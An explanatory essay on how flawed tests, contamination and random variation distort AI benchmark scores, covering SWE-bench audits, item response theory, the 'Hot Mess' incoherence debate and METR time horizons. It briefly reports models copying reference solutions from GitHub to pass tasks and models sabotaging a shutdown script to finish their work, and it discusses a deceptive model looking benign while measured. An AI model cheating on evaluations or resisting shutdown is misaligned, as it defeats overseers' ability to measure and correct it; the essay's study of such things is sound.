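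Suppose five return values are equally reasonable but the test accepts only one. Even an ideal programmer would pass just 20% of the time, so an 80% failure rate is irreducible given the issue and the code. The item is also defective, because the test rejects four out of five good fixes. An evaluator could repair it by stating the required value in the issue or making the test accept all five. But if the project's code already showed which value to return, missing it would be a capability failure.

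### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove unfair tasks from SWE-bench. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 as a new benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI therefore examined whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the reasoning model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. The audit found material flaws in 59.4% of the problems. The problem counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

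| Finding | Share of audited problems | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tests enforce one particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check features that the description leaves out | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other material flaws | 5.1% | 7 |
| No material flaw found | 40.6% | 56 |

One coding problem with an overly strict test comes from Pylint, a tool for checking Python code. Pylint includes a program that draws diagrams of the parts of a piece of software. The task, described in an issue, is to make this program read type hints, which are notes in the code that mark, for example, a variable as holding text. The developers' solution includes a new function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden test file starts by importing that function by name. The issue doesn't mention `get_annotation`, and a correct fix doesn't need a function of that name. But if a model's fix gives the function another name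 or puts the same logic elsewhere, the import fails and Python stops before it runs any test in the file. The model then gets no credit, even if its diagrams are correct.

A problem from the mathematics library SymPy shows how tests can cover too much. The developers fixed three faults in one function at the same time. The task describes only one, but the tests check all three. Models often fixed the described fault and then failed the tests for the other two.

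### From 138 problems to the whole benchmark

The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the 500, while the best models were failing 19.1%. If the flawed problems were impossible, a perfect programmer could score only 83.6%, and a model scoring 80.9% could gain at most 2.7 points. However, OpenAI chose which problems to audit based on o3's failures and does not say how many of the 82 the best models failed.

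Later scores show that at least one model could pass most of the 82 flawed problems. Vals AI's results by difficulty imply that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved about 484 of the 500 problems. Only 418 problems are outside the flawed group, so it must have passed at least about 66 of the 82.

OpenAI audited problems that o3 often failed. Unfair tests cause failures, so the sample was bound to contain an unusually high share of flawed problems. The 59.4% therefore does not apply to the whole benchmark, and the audit does not show how many of the other 362 problems are flawed.

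Aggarwal and Hu estimated the share of tasks in the whole benchmark with overly strict tests by using two language models to compare each task's description with its tests. They flagged a task if both models' outputs indicated that the tests would reject some reasonable fix, which flagged 117 tasks, or 23%. The rate was 85% among tasks that none of the 30 best leaderboard submissions had solved, and 5% among tasks that at least 90% of them had solved. On tasks with known answers, the method caught 89% of the overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. Those were clear cases, so the method may be less accurate on borderline ones.

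An earlier review extrapolated more carefully from a selected sample. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found 85 problems that none of the top five submissions had solved. They checked 40 of these and judged 14 (35%) invalid. Applying that rate only to the unsolved problems gives about 30 invalid ones, or 6% of the benchmark. They also applied it to problems that only one or two of the submissions had solved, which raised the estimate to 10%.

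OpenAI's 82 flawed problems already exceed that upper estimate, even though Brand and Denain counted doubtful cases as invalid. The samples differed, but the gap also suggests that experts disagree about how much a programmer should be able to infer. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page still cites the 5–10% estimate but now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

### Grading the same answers again

On average, the 30 best submissions solved 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. Unfair tests could explain this gap, but the flagged tasks could also have been harder to program. Aggarwal and Hu therefore changed the tests and graded the same answers again.

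One audit examined 2,186 failed fixes for flagged tasks. Each had passed the tests of existing features and failed only tests of the requested change. A language model rewrote the tests to loosen requirements that the task description did not state. The new tests still had to reject the unfixed code and accept both the developers' solution and the fixes that had passed before. Of the failed fixes, 61% passed the new tests.

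Some of those fixes may be wrong, since looser tests can also let bad fixes through. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the language model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the fixes that had previously failed now passed. Most of these fixes came from five tasks. In four of those tasks, the fixes they inspected handled the reported case but missed a related one. Counting every newly accepted fix on the flagged tasks would add 33 to 60 solved tasks to each of the 30 submissions, but that is an upper limit on how many tasks had correct fixes that the strict tests rejected.

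Aggarwal and Hu also found more flagged tasks among the harder ones. Overly strict tests can therefore make errors rise with difficulty even if the models program equally well at every level of difficulty. Such tests do not explain the whole rise, because the fair tasks also differ in how hard they are to program.

### Passing a test that should be nearly impossible

OpenAI became suspicious when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors had considered almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only` that the task description does not clearly specify. The model's written reasoning included the parameter and a guess that Django had added it in version 4.1 or 4.2. The model had evidently learned about the parameter from material published after the developers' fix.

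The description and the old code limit how often anyone can pass. A model that consistently exceeds this limit must have other information. OpenAI does not say how many nearly impossible tasks GPT-5.2 attempted, but suppose there were 82 and the best guess had a 10% chance of passing each one. A model without other information would pass about eight, and its chance of passing 31 or more would be less than one in a billion if the guesses were independent.

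This argument depends on the auditors' estimate of what is possible, and they may have overlooked clues in the project's code that could let a model pass by good inference. OpenAI therefore looked for direct evidence of leaked solutions, which researchers call *contamination*. For each task, it had GPT-5 prompt three other models for up to 15 turns to test what they had memorized. All three reproduced parts of some original fixes or task descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one fix, including the line numbers, when given little more than the task's ID. Because GPT-5 had access to the solutions, another model checked that its prompts had not revealed too much.

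These results prove that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not that memory explains every success. They also show how leaked solutions can hide unfair tests. A model that remembers `edit_only` passes, so the task looks fair, even though an equally good programmer without that memory fails. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, so it stopped reporting them and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

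### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, created SWE-Bench Pro with longer tasks and more detailed instructions. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited these tasks too and published *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* in July 2026.

An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated them by running tests and studying the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final judgement on each one, finding 200 broken. In a separate review, five engineers assessed each flagged task and found 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and stopped recommending it.

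A model could score 80.3% even if 30% of the tasks are broken, because some broken tasks are too easy to pass. Their tests check only part of the requested feature and accept incomplete fixes. The table shows how much this could explain.

| | AI agents' review | Engineers' review |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Main flaw is that tests check too little | 4.1% | 9.4% |
| Other broken tasks | 23.3% | 24.7% |
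| Highest possible score if the other broken tasks were impossible | 76.7% | 75.3% |

Lenient tests cannot fully explain the 80.3% score, which is above both limits. Even if the model solved every sound or lenient task, it must also have passed at least 26 to 37 of the other broken ones. It could have guessed the missing details, inferred them from the code or known the solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

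*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one leading model had copied the reference solution from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With access to GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks.

Dan and colleagues, most of whom work at Scale AI, then repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed 89. Of the repairs, 228 mainly concerned the grading software or the computing environment, so the total of 480 repaired or removed tasks is not comparable with OpenAI's 30%. Unstated requirements were the main problem in 141 tasks.

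Adding a missing requirement to a task's instructions shows whether its omission caused the failures. In one task, a program had to report the names of applications on a Mac. When it could not read an application's name, two AI systems followed the instructions and reported the folder name, "Sample.app", but the hidden test required "Sample". No system had solved the original task, but all five systems in the comparison solved it once the instructions included the requirement to remove ".app". Of 27 tasks with repaired instructions, no system tested had solved 18 in their original version, and all the leading systems now solve 15.

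The best system solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the new version, so much of the earlier error probably came from missing information or faulty grading. But some of the systems are newer, and the developers' fixes were public before the systems were trained, so better programming ability and memorized fixes may also have contributed.

### Benchmarks with newly written tasks

Writing new tasks reduces the risk of leaked solutions but does not guarantee fair grading. *Veritas* (2026) found that the graders for 27 of the 82 tasks it audited in Agents' Last Exam, another test of AI agents, accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one. *TestJack* (2026) found that 29 of the 113 tasks written for DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, had prompts that left at least one requirement ambiguous. The official tests do not always check the ambiguous behaviour, so an unclear prompt does not always lower a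 model's score.

In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) set a rule for the experts who wrote their 100 tasks: "Difficulty must come from reasoning, never from withheld information." A task may rely on an unwritten convention that a programmer can discover in the code, but not on a fact that appears nowhere. The grading program must give full marks to the task author's solution and zero to the unchanged code. For 35 tasks, it must also accept a different valid solution, which tests whether the grading is too strict. For 30 tasks, it must reject attempts to cheat.

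### Finding wrong answer keys from the pattern of errors

Expert review is expensive, so *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) uses models' answers to look for faulty questions. It analyzes the answers of 114 models to 20,986 multiple-choice questions from seven benchmarks. If stronger models match the answer key for a question less often than weaker ones, the key may be wrong.

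Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, describes the probability that a model with ability θ matches the key as

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A very weak model matches the answer key with probability c, and an extremely strong one with probability d. On a hard but fair question, b is high and d is close to 1, so the strongest models eventually succeed. If the key is wrong, d is close to 0.

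For each question, Land and Bikel fitted the formula once with d = 1 and once with d = 0, and flagged the question if d = 0 fitted better. The invented percentages below show what the method can and can't distinguish on four-option questions.

| Question | Weak models matching the key | Average models | Strong models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, with a correct key | 25% | 40% | 85% |
| Wrong key | 25% | 12% | 2% |
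| Correct key, but a tempting wrong option | 25% | 12% | 2% |
| Too hard for every model | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The method flagged 874 questions, and 81% of them had a wrong answer key or no single best answer. Of the 200 it ranked most suspicious, 95% had a wrong answer key. But most of these verdicts came from GPT-5.4, after it read other models' arguments, and not from a panel of human experts, so the percentages could be too high if strong models share the same mistakes.

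The method also flagged six of 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that experts had checked. Land and Bikel treated the answer keys to these questions as correct and suggested that strong models had chosen a plausible wrong option. The models' answers alone cannot show whether the key or the models are wrong, so someone still has to examine the question.

The method is less reliable with fewer models. Among the 100 most suspicious questions, the share with a wrong answer key fell from 98% with all 114 models to 85% with 15 and 71% with seven. The method also excludes the 27 questions that every ordinary language model in the study got wrong, because they do not distinguish strong models from weak ones. This exclusion is a serious limitation for measuring the most that models can do, since few or no models answer the hardest questions correctly. Land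 and Bikel inspected the 27 questions by hand.

Wrong answer keys can also reveal contamination. On tests of models that rate other models' answers, Skywork-Reward V2 matched the suspicious keys 78% of the time, while similar models matched them 38% of the time. It may have learned those keys in training, just as GPT-5.2 had apparently learned about `edit_only`, or it may apply the same faulty rules that produced them.

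### Telling hard problems from impossible ones

Even expert review may stop working as models improve. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that once problems exceed human ability, people cannot tell whether a problem is truly difficult, ambiguous or badly posed. If no reviewer can solve a problem or follow a proposed solution, a model may have failed either because it is too weak or because no solution exists.

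One proposed remedy is to have people check specific claims of error instead of whole solutions. Eight models wrote 352 mathematics questions and answered one another's. To challenge a question, a model had to point to a particular fault, such as two incompatible interpretations. Other models judged each challenge, and people with advanced degrees decided the cases where those models disagreed. When much weaker models replaced the human judges, the ranking of the eight models hardly changed. This suggests that a reviewer can check a precise objection without being able to solve the problem. The method may work less well outside mathematics, where a single counterexample can settle a dispute.

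The coding audits support this view for one kind of flaw. Without knowing how to draw the diagrams, a reviewer can see that a test requires `get_annotation` and that the issue never mentions it. Showing that a task has no flaws is harder. Three experts had reviewed each task in SWE-bench Verified before OpenAI found 82 flawed ones. Dan and colleagues had strong AI systems attempt every SWE-Bench Pro task, then examined the failures. This flagged 39 tasks that comparing the instructions with the tests had missed. Some flaws appear only when a capable solver writes a reasonable answer that the tests reject.

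For some tasks, a proof can replace the reviewer's judgement. In *Vero* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents write software and prove that it meets exact requirements, an agent can also submit a computer-checked proof that no program could meet them. This method would have identified impossible tasks like the unsolvable river-crossing puzzles in Apple's experiment, but it works only when the requirements are in a formal language. A task may be impossible even if no agent finds such a proof.

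A working solution shows that a task is possible, but not that the grading is fair, because whoever wrote the solution may have known what the tests require. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, all seven models scored between 2.3% and 2.7% on the hardest task, although its author's solution earned full marks. Dan and colleagues required stronger evidence when their engineers revised a task's instructions. A second engineer, who had not seen the original task or its solution, had to pass the hidden tests using only the new instructions. For problems that no human can solve, this kind of evidence could come only from another AI system, and evaluators would first have to rule out that it had seen the answer.

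## Repeated runs of the same model

Auditing a benchmark takes expert time, but running a model again on the same question takes little effort. A model chooses its words partly at random, so it may solve a problem on one run and fail it on the next. The question and the answer key have not changed, so the difference must come from the model.

When the input determines the answer, variation between runs is reducible error, even though it looks like noise, because a better model would give that answer every time. Consistent failure is harder to interpret. A model scores zero on every run if it cannot solve the problem, but also if it always answers correctly and the answer key is wrong.

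### Two ways to fail half the time

Suppose a model gets a question about train times right on half its runs. The runs are independent, and its wrong answers are spread evenly over five other times. The model also scores 50% on a set of calendar questions, but there it gives each question the same answer on every run, so it always gets the same half right.

| | Train question | Calendar questions |
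|---|---|---|
| Score with one run per question | 50% | 50% |
| Correct runs out of 16 | usually 5 to 11 | 0 or 16 |
| Majority vote of 16 runs | about 95% | 50% |
| At least one of 16 runs correct | over 99.9% | 50% |
| All of 4 runs correct | 6% | 50% |
| One run, after correcting wrong keys | 50% | 60% |

Majority voting returns the most frequent answer, so it helps only when the correct answer is the most frequent one. If the model instead gave the right time on 40% of runs and one particular wrong time on the other 60%, a vote of 101 runs would be right only about 2% of the time. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a formula for how quickly voting settles. With K independent runs, A possible answers and a gap of γ between the probabilities of the two most frequent answers, the vote returns the most frequent one with probability at least

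1 − (A − 1)e^(−Kγ²/2).

For the original train question, A is 6 and γ is 0.4, so the probability of getting the right answer from 100 runs is at least 99.8%.

Best-of-many sampling counts a success if any run is correct. Using it in practice requires something that can recognise the correct answer, such as a program that checks a proof. It is a poor test of ability on multiple-choice questions, because a model that guesses among four options will be right at least once in 16 runs 99% of the time.

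The last row of the table assumes that the answer key is wrong for a fifth of the calendar questions the model always fails, and that the model's answers to those questions are right. No amount of voting or sampling would reveal these errors in the key, but a person who checked it could find them.

A question with varying results can also be defective. If a hidden test accepts only one of several reasonable return values, as in the Django date-field task, a model that picks a value at random will pass on some runs and fail on others. Making the model consistent would not raise its average score across many such tasks.

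### How many runs are enough

A few failures in a row do not prove that a model always fails. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) estimates the model's success rate on each question. If every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely beforehand, the best estimate after c successes in N runs is (c + 1)/(N + 2). Five failures in five runs give an estimate of 14%, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 39%. Thirty failures in thirty runs lower these figures to 3% and 9%.

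### What voting leaves uncorrected

Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, gave 150 competition mathematics questions to three open models and collected 16 responses per question. The majority vote was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one of the 16 responses was right 87.7% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer was among the responses only 43% of the time, so even a perfect method of choosing among them would have left more than half of the wrong votes uncorrected.

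Some of these errors were avoidable. Ma and Zhang had the same models write programs to solve the questions, and replaced the answer chosen by vote when at least six of eight programs agreed on a different one. This corrected 2.6 wrong answers per 100 cases and made no correct answers wrong. Eight more ordinary responses from the same model rarely changed the vote. Repeated runs with one kind of prompt therefore show how a model performs with that kind of prompt, and it may do better when asked in a different way.

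### When every run fails

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 recent models on 544 tasks that most people find easy, such as counting objects in a picture. The tasks came in families of four similar versions, and each model attempted every version six times. The strictest score required 16 correct answers, four on each version. On average, about half of the shortfall on this score came from versions that a model failed in all six runs, and half from versions that it failed in only some of them.

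Many of the consistent failures might have come from defective prompts if the researchers had not audited them. They had kept only prompts that at least one model had failed, and selecting them this way also favoured prompts with wrong answer keys. They removed 64 of 315 families because too few people could solve them, then another 115, nearly half of the rest, because of problems such as ambiguity, wrong answer keys or faulty grading.

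When one of the 12 best models still failed any run in a family, it usually failed on only one version and solved the other three every time. So a model can fail one prompt repeatedly and still have the general skill. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, although it had passed the audit. That version may contain a real difficulty or a flaw that the reviewers missed, and rerunning the models would not show which.

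Arithmetic errors are easier to interpret because anyone can check the answer key. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that models' repeated failures on simple mathematics problems often depended on the particular numbers used. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, for example, failed on 35 × 43. Such errors are capability failures, even though the model handles similar problems correctly.

In coding, the cause is less clear. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times each on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. A model's fixes for a task usually either passed every time or failed every time. On 19 tasks, GPT-5 submitted a fix in all five runs and every fix failed, and on eight tasks no model succeeded in any run. Failed fixes for the same task resembled one another much more than fixes for different tasks did, and Mehta concluded that the models kept misreading the task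 in the same way.

But fixes for the same bug would resemble one another anyway. A model would also repeat itself if it kept writing a correct fix that the tests rejected, and OpenAI's audit found many such tests in this benchmark. To find the cause, someone would have to compare the failed fixes with the task descriptions.

### The Hot Mess of AI

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used repeated runs to study a broader question about how advanced AI will fail. It might consistently pursue a goal that its developers did not intend, or it might be a "hot mess" whose actions serve no stable goal. They split error into squared bias and variance across runs, and defined *incoherence* as

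total variance / total error,

with both totals summed over all questions. A score of 0 means that all errors are consistent, and a score of 1 means that they are all inconsistent.

One version of the measure extends the Brier score to several options. Let y be a list with 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, let f be one run's answer in the same form, and let f̄ be the average answer over all runs. Then

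average of |y − f|² = |y − f̄|² + average of |f − f̄|².

The first term on the right is the squared bias and the second is the variance. For the train question, f̄ is 0.5 for the correct time and 0.1 for each of the five wrong ones. The total error is 1.0, of which 0.3 is squared bias and 0.7 is variance, so incoherence is 70%. Incoherence is zero for the calendar questions.

The paper's main formula uses logarithms of probabilities and a different kind of average. If each run names a single option, that formula attributes almost all of the error on the train question to variance. The percentages therefore depend on the formula, but Hägele and colleagues found similar trends with both formulas.

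The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, with at least 30 runs per question. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions from GPQA and MMLU, coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and questions about a model's own attitudes, such as whether it minds being switched off. For GPQA and MMLU, the sample questions in the prompt also varied, so the variance there includes sensitivity to the prompt.

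The clearest finding was that incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Models reason longer on harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared shorter and longer runs on the same question. Accuracy was similar, but errors were more incoherent in the longer runs. Small random mistakes may accumulate over many steps, as in the puzzle experiments, but the study did not test this explanation.

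Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. As model size increased, errors became less incoherent on easy MMLU questions, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed level or rose, and that trend was noisy.

A separate experiment trained small transformers, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The function was

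f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b),

where x has four coordinates, b is the lowest point and A sets how steeply the function rises in each direction. Each trained model then took 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger models ended closer to b, and their bias fell faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues infer that models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably.

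The variance in this result comes from differences between starting points, not between repeated runs. The transformers always chose their most probable output, so a second run from the same starting point would have given the same result. A model that always made the same mistake from a given starting point, but different mistakes from different starting points, would count as incoherent here, although repeated runs from any one point would fail in exactly the same way.

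Hägele and colleagues also averaged the probabilities from several o4-mini runs on GPQA. With E runs in each average, the variance fell in proportion to 1/E and the bias did not change. On the train question, averaging a very large number of runs would reduce the error from 1.0 to 0.3. Majority voting would remove nearly all of the error, because it keeps only the most frequent answer. Both methods are often impractical for an agent whose actions cannot be undone.

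### The dispute over "incoherence"

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, the user RobertM argued that the paper switches between its technical definition of incoherence and the ordinary meaning of the word. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be extremely "incoherent" by the definition, but RobertM saw no reason to rule out that it would coherently pursue harmful goals. RobertM also objected that the small transformers' bias came from a lack of ability, which is not evidence about misaligned goals. He added that most of the experiments showed incoherence falling or staying level as models grew.

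One of the paper's authors agreed that "coherence" was a confusing word and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The author also accepted that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence", and the revised blog post by Hägele and colleagues calls the relationship with model intelligence "inconsistent".

The authors, however, defended the main argument. They thought high variance and low bias would be much better, because any unintended goal would differ from run to run. A model that deceived its developers in pursuit of a goal would consistently produce an unwanted outcome, which would show up as bias. In an exchange with another commenter, RobertM said that such a model could look "incoherent" but friendly while people were measuring it.

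Part of the disagreement is about what incoherence can show, since it is variance's share of the total error and can rise even when variance falls. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.20 and a variance of 0.20, and a larger one has 0.05 and 0.10. The larger model has half the variance, but its incoherence is 67% instead of 50%. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) reports that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend in the raw data of Hägele and colleagues.

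*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* challenges the finding on reasoning length. For many questions, a long chain of reasoning can plausibly justify more of the answer options than a short one. Longer runs would then disagree with each other more because of the questions, whichever model was answering. The correlation would still hold, but it would be weaker evidence about how models work. If the answer keys are right, the variation is still a capability failure.

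### What the measure counts as bias

The decomposition cannot show why a model is consistently wrong. Hägele and colleagues assume that outcomes contain no irreducible noise and that every label is correct, so the formula has no separate term for noise or incorrect labels. If a model always gives the right answer but the answer key is wrong, the whole error counts as the model's bias. The error of a perfect forecaster who always gives 70% to an event with a 70% chance also counts entirely as bias.

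A few wrong keys can change the result considerably. Suppose the squared bias and the variance, averaged over a benchmark, are both 0.06, so incoherence is 50%. Now suppose another 3% of the questions have wrong keys and the model always answers them correctly. Each of these questions contributes an error of 2, which together adds about 0.06 to the average squared bias and lowers incoherence to about 33%. If questions that need longer reasoning have more wrong keys, they would hide some of the rise in incoherence, so wrong keys probably don't explain that rise.

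Ambiguous questions could shift the measure in the opposite direction, because a model may choose a different reading on each run. Graham and colleagues cite experiments in which models sabotaged a shutdown script to finish their task. The behaviour largely disappeared once the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority. A model's answers may also vary because it has no preference between the options.

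To exclude ambiguity and indifference as causes of incoherence, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short, clear questions that had either high stakes or an obviously desirable answer. They asked each model every question 20 times and used another model to group the responses into incompatible positions. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard models were highly consistent, taking a single position on 71% to 94% of the questions. Part of the incoherence in other studies may therefore come from ambiguity or indifference. However, clear questions with obvious answers are also easy, so this result does not show whether models would be equally consistent on hard questions with one correct answer.

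## Long agent tasks and claims about the most a model can do

When a model fails a task on every run, developers and outside reviewers may take this as evidence that the model isn't dangerous. A model that can't complete long computer tasks, for example, probably can't carry out a large cyberattack by itself. This reasoning is sound only if the model fails because it lacks the ability, and not because of flawed tasks, missing information or a poor test setup.

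Much of the evidence on long tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents (models that use tools to work through a task in many steps). METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it, and agents fail more often on longer tasks.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced its method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), using 170 tasks. The current version, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR (2026) added 73 tasks, so it must also have dropped 15, which were flawed according to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*.

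METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures the length of a task. For most tasks, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years of experience to work as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If two people succeed in 4 and 9 hours, the length is √(4 × 9) = 6 hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the time someone took while checking the task for faults.

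Before the main test, METR tries the model on a smaller set of tasks to choose suitable software and tools. It then runs the agent six times on each task in the main set. Reviewers look for runs where the agent cheated and check that it had a large enough token budget.

METR then fits a logistic curve to the results. If a task takes a person t hours, the predicted probability that the agent succeeds is

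P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β log₂(h/t))).

Here h is the *50% time horizon*, the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time, and β is the steepness of the curve. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by e^β. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the average β for the original tasks is about 0.6. At that value, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/200 of it. An agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 2 hours and a 99% horizon of about 3 minutes. METR does not report 99% horizons, partly because doing so would require many more very short tasks and partly because a few broken tasks could distort the result.

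A two-hour horizon means that an agent's average success rate on two-hour tasks is about 50%, but its chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The estimates have become less precise as models have improved. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the task set contains few very long tasks, and that the human completion times for those tasks are more often guesses. METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The choice of statistical method also matters more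 now. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a mistake in its regularization had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older models.

### Is human time a good measure of difficulty?

The time a person needs is a useful measure of complexity because it doesn't depend on how well the tested model performs. It also predicts how difficult tasks are for models. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) estimated the difficulty of METR's original tasks from models' successes and failures alone. A straight line relating this difficulty to the logarithm of human time explained 81% of the variation.

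*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a straight-line relationship between task length and difficulty. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

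People also fail some of the tasks. METR excludes failed attempts when it calculates task lengths, because people often fail for reasons unrelated to difficulty. But a failed attempt can still be informative. Suppose a third person gives up on the six-hour task after 12 hours and would have needed 16. Including the 16 hours would raise the geometric mean to 8.3 hours.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raises models' time horizons by 28–47%. If the measured human times were all off in the same direction by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's data are therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving than of the longest task a particular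 model can do.

Human failures matter even more if the standard is human performance instead of a fixed 50% success rate. The LessWrong post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* estimates the task length at which METR's human testers would start to do better than Claude Opus 4.5. The result is more than 800,000 years, which the post warns against taking literally. The figure is so large because the model had roughly caught up with the people in METR's data. If people with better incentives had done twice as well on the longest tasks, the estimate would have been 36 minutes. Such comparisons depend heavily on how hard the people tried, just as a fair forecasting contest depends on giving the human experts enough time.

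### Tasks that no model can pass

Suppose 30% of eight-hour tasks are impossible to pass, perhaps because hidden tests require unstated details, as in the coding benchmarks OpenAI audited. A model that solves 90% of the other tasks scores 0.7 × 90% = 63% overall. Even a perfect model scores only 70%, so no model can reach an 80% success rate on tasks of that length.

METR's formula has no such ceiling. Under the formula, a capable enough model always succeeds, so an impossible task counts as a very hard one. The table shows the effect in an invented example with two groups of tasks, one of 15-minute tasks and one of eight-hour tasks. Every model solves 99% of the 15-minute tasks, all of which are sound. Each model's horizon comes from drawing METR's curve through its results on the two groups.

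| Share of passable eight-hour tasks that the model solves | 50% horizon if all tasks are passable | 80% horizon if all are passable | 50% horizon if 30% of eight-hour tasks are impossible | 80% horizon if 30% are impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17.5 hours | 4.9 hours | 7.8 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 90% | about 190 hours | 26 hours | 12.6 hours | 3.9 hours |
| 100% | no limit | no limit | 17.5 hours | 4.9 hours |

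The impossible tasks reduce the 90% model's 50% horizon from about 190 hours to under 13. They also hide most of the difference between models. A model that never fails a passable eight-hour task appears to have a 50% horizon of 17.5 hours, the same as a model that solves 70% of sound tasks.

The 190-hour figure is also unreliable because it comes from extending the curve far beyond the longest tasks in the example. When a model passes nearly every task, small changes in its score on the longest ones produce huge changes in the horizon, so a few faulty tasks can determine the result.

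METR designs its tasks to be well specified, and nothing suggests that 30% of them are impossible. A person working from the instructions has completed most of them, which is a stronger safeguard than a design review. Tasks that nobody has completed lack this safeguard, and the completion times for long tasks are more likely to be guesses.

If a later, stronger model passes a task without cheating or already knowing the solution, the task was possible, and earlier models failed it because of limited ability. With a 12-hour horizon and a β of 0.6, Claude Opus 4.6 should pass about 83% of two-hour tasks, so at most 17% of them would be impossible. GPT-5 always failed about a third of the tasks near that length, so at least half of those consistent failures would be due to limited ability. But if the true horizon is 5.3 hours, the bottom of the confidence interval, Opus 4.6 would pass only 70%,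 and that minimum would fall to about a tenth. METR also changed its task set between the two tests, so the comparison is rough.

The check doesn't help with tasks that every model still fails. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, Liu and colleagues analysed only tasks that at least one model had solved. This makes statistical sense, because if every model fails a task, any sufficiently high difficulty fits the data equally well. But excluding the other tasks removes the hardest sound ones along with any impossible ones.

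### Two mistakes about what a model can do

An evaluator who treats failures on flawed or unpredictable tasks as evidence of inability will underestimate the model. Suppose a developer promises stronger security once a model passes 75% of a set of long hacking tasks. If 30% of the tasks are impossible, no model can reach the threshold, and the promise will never take effect.

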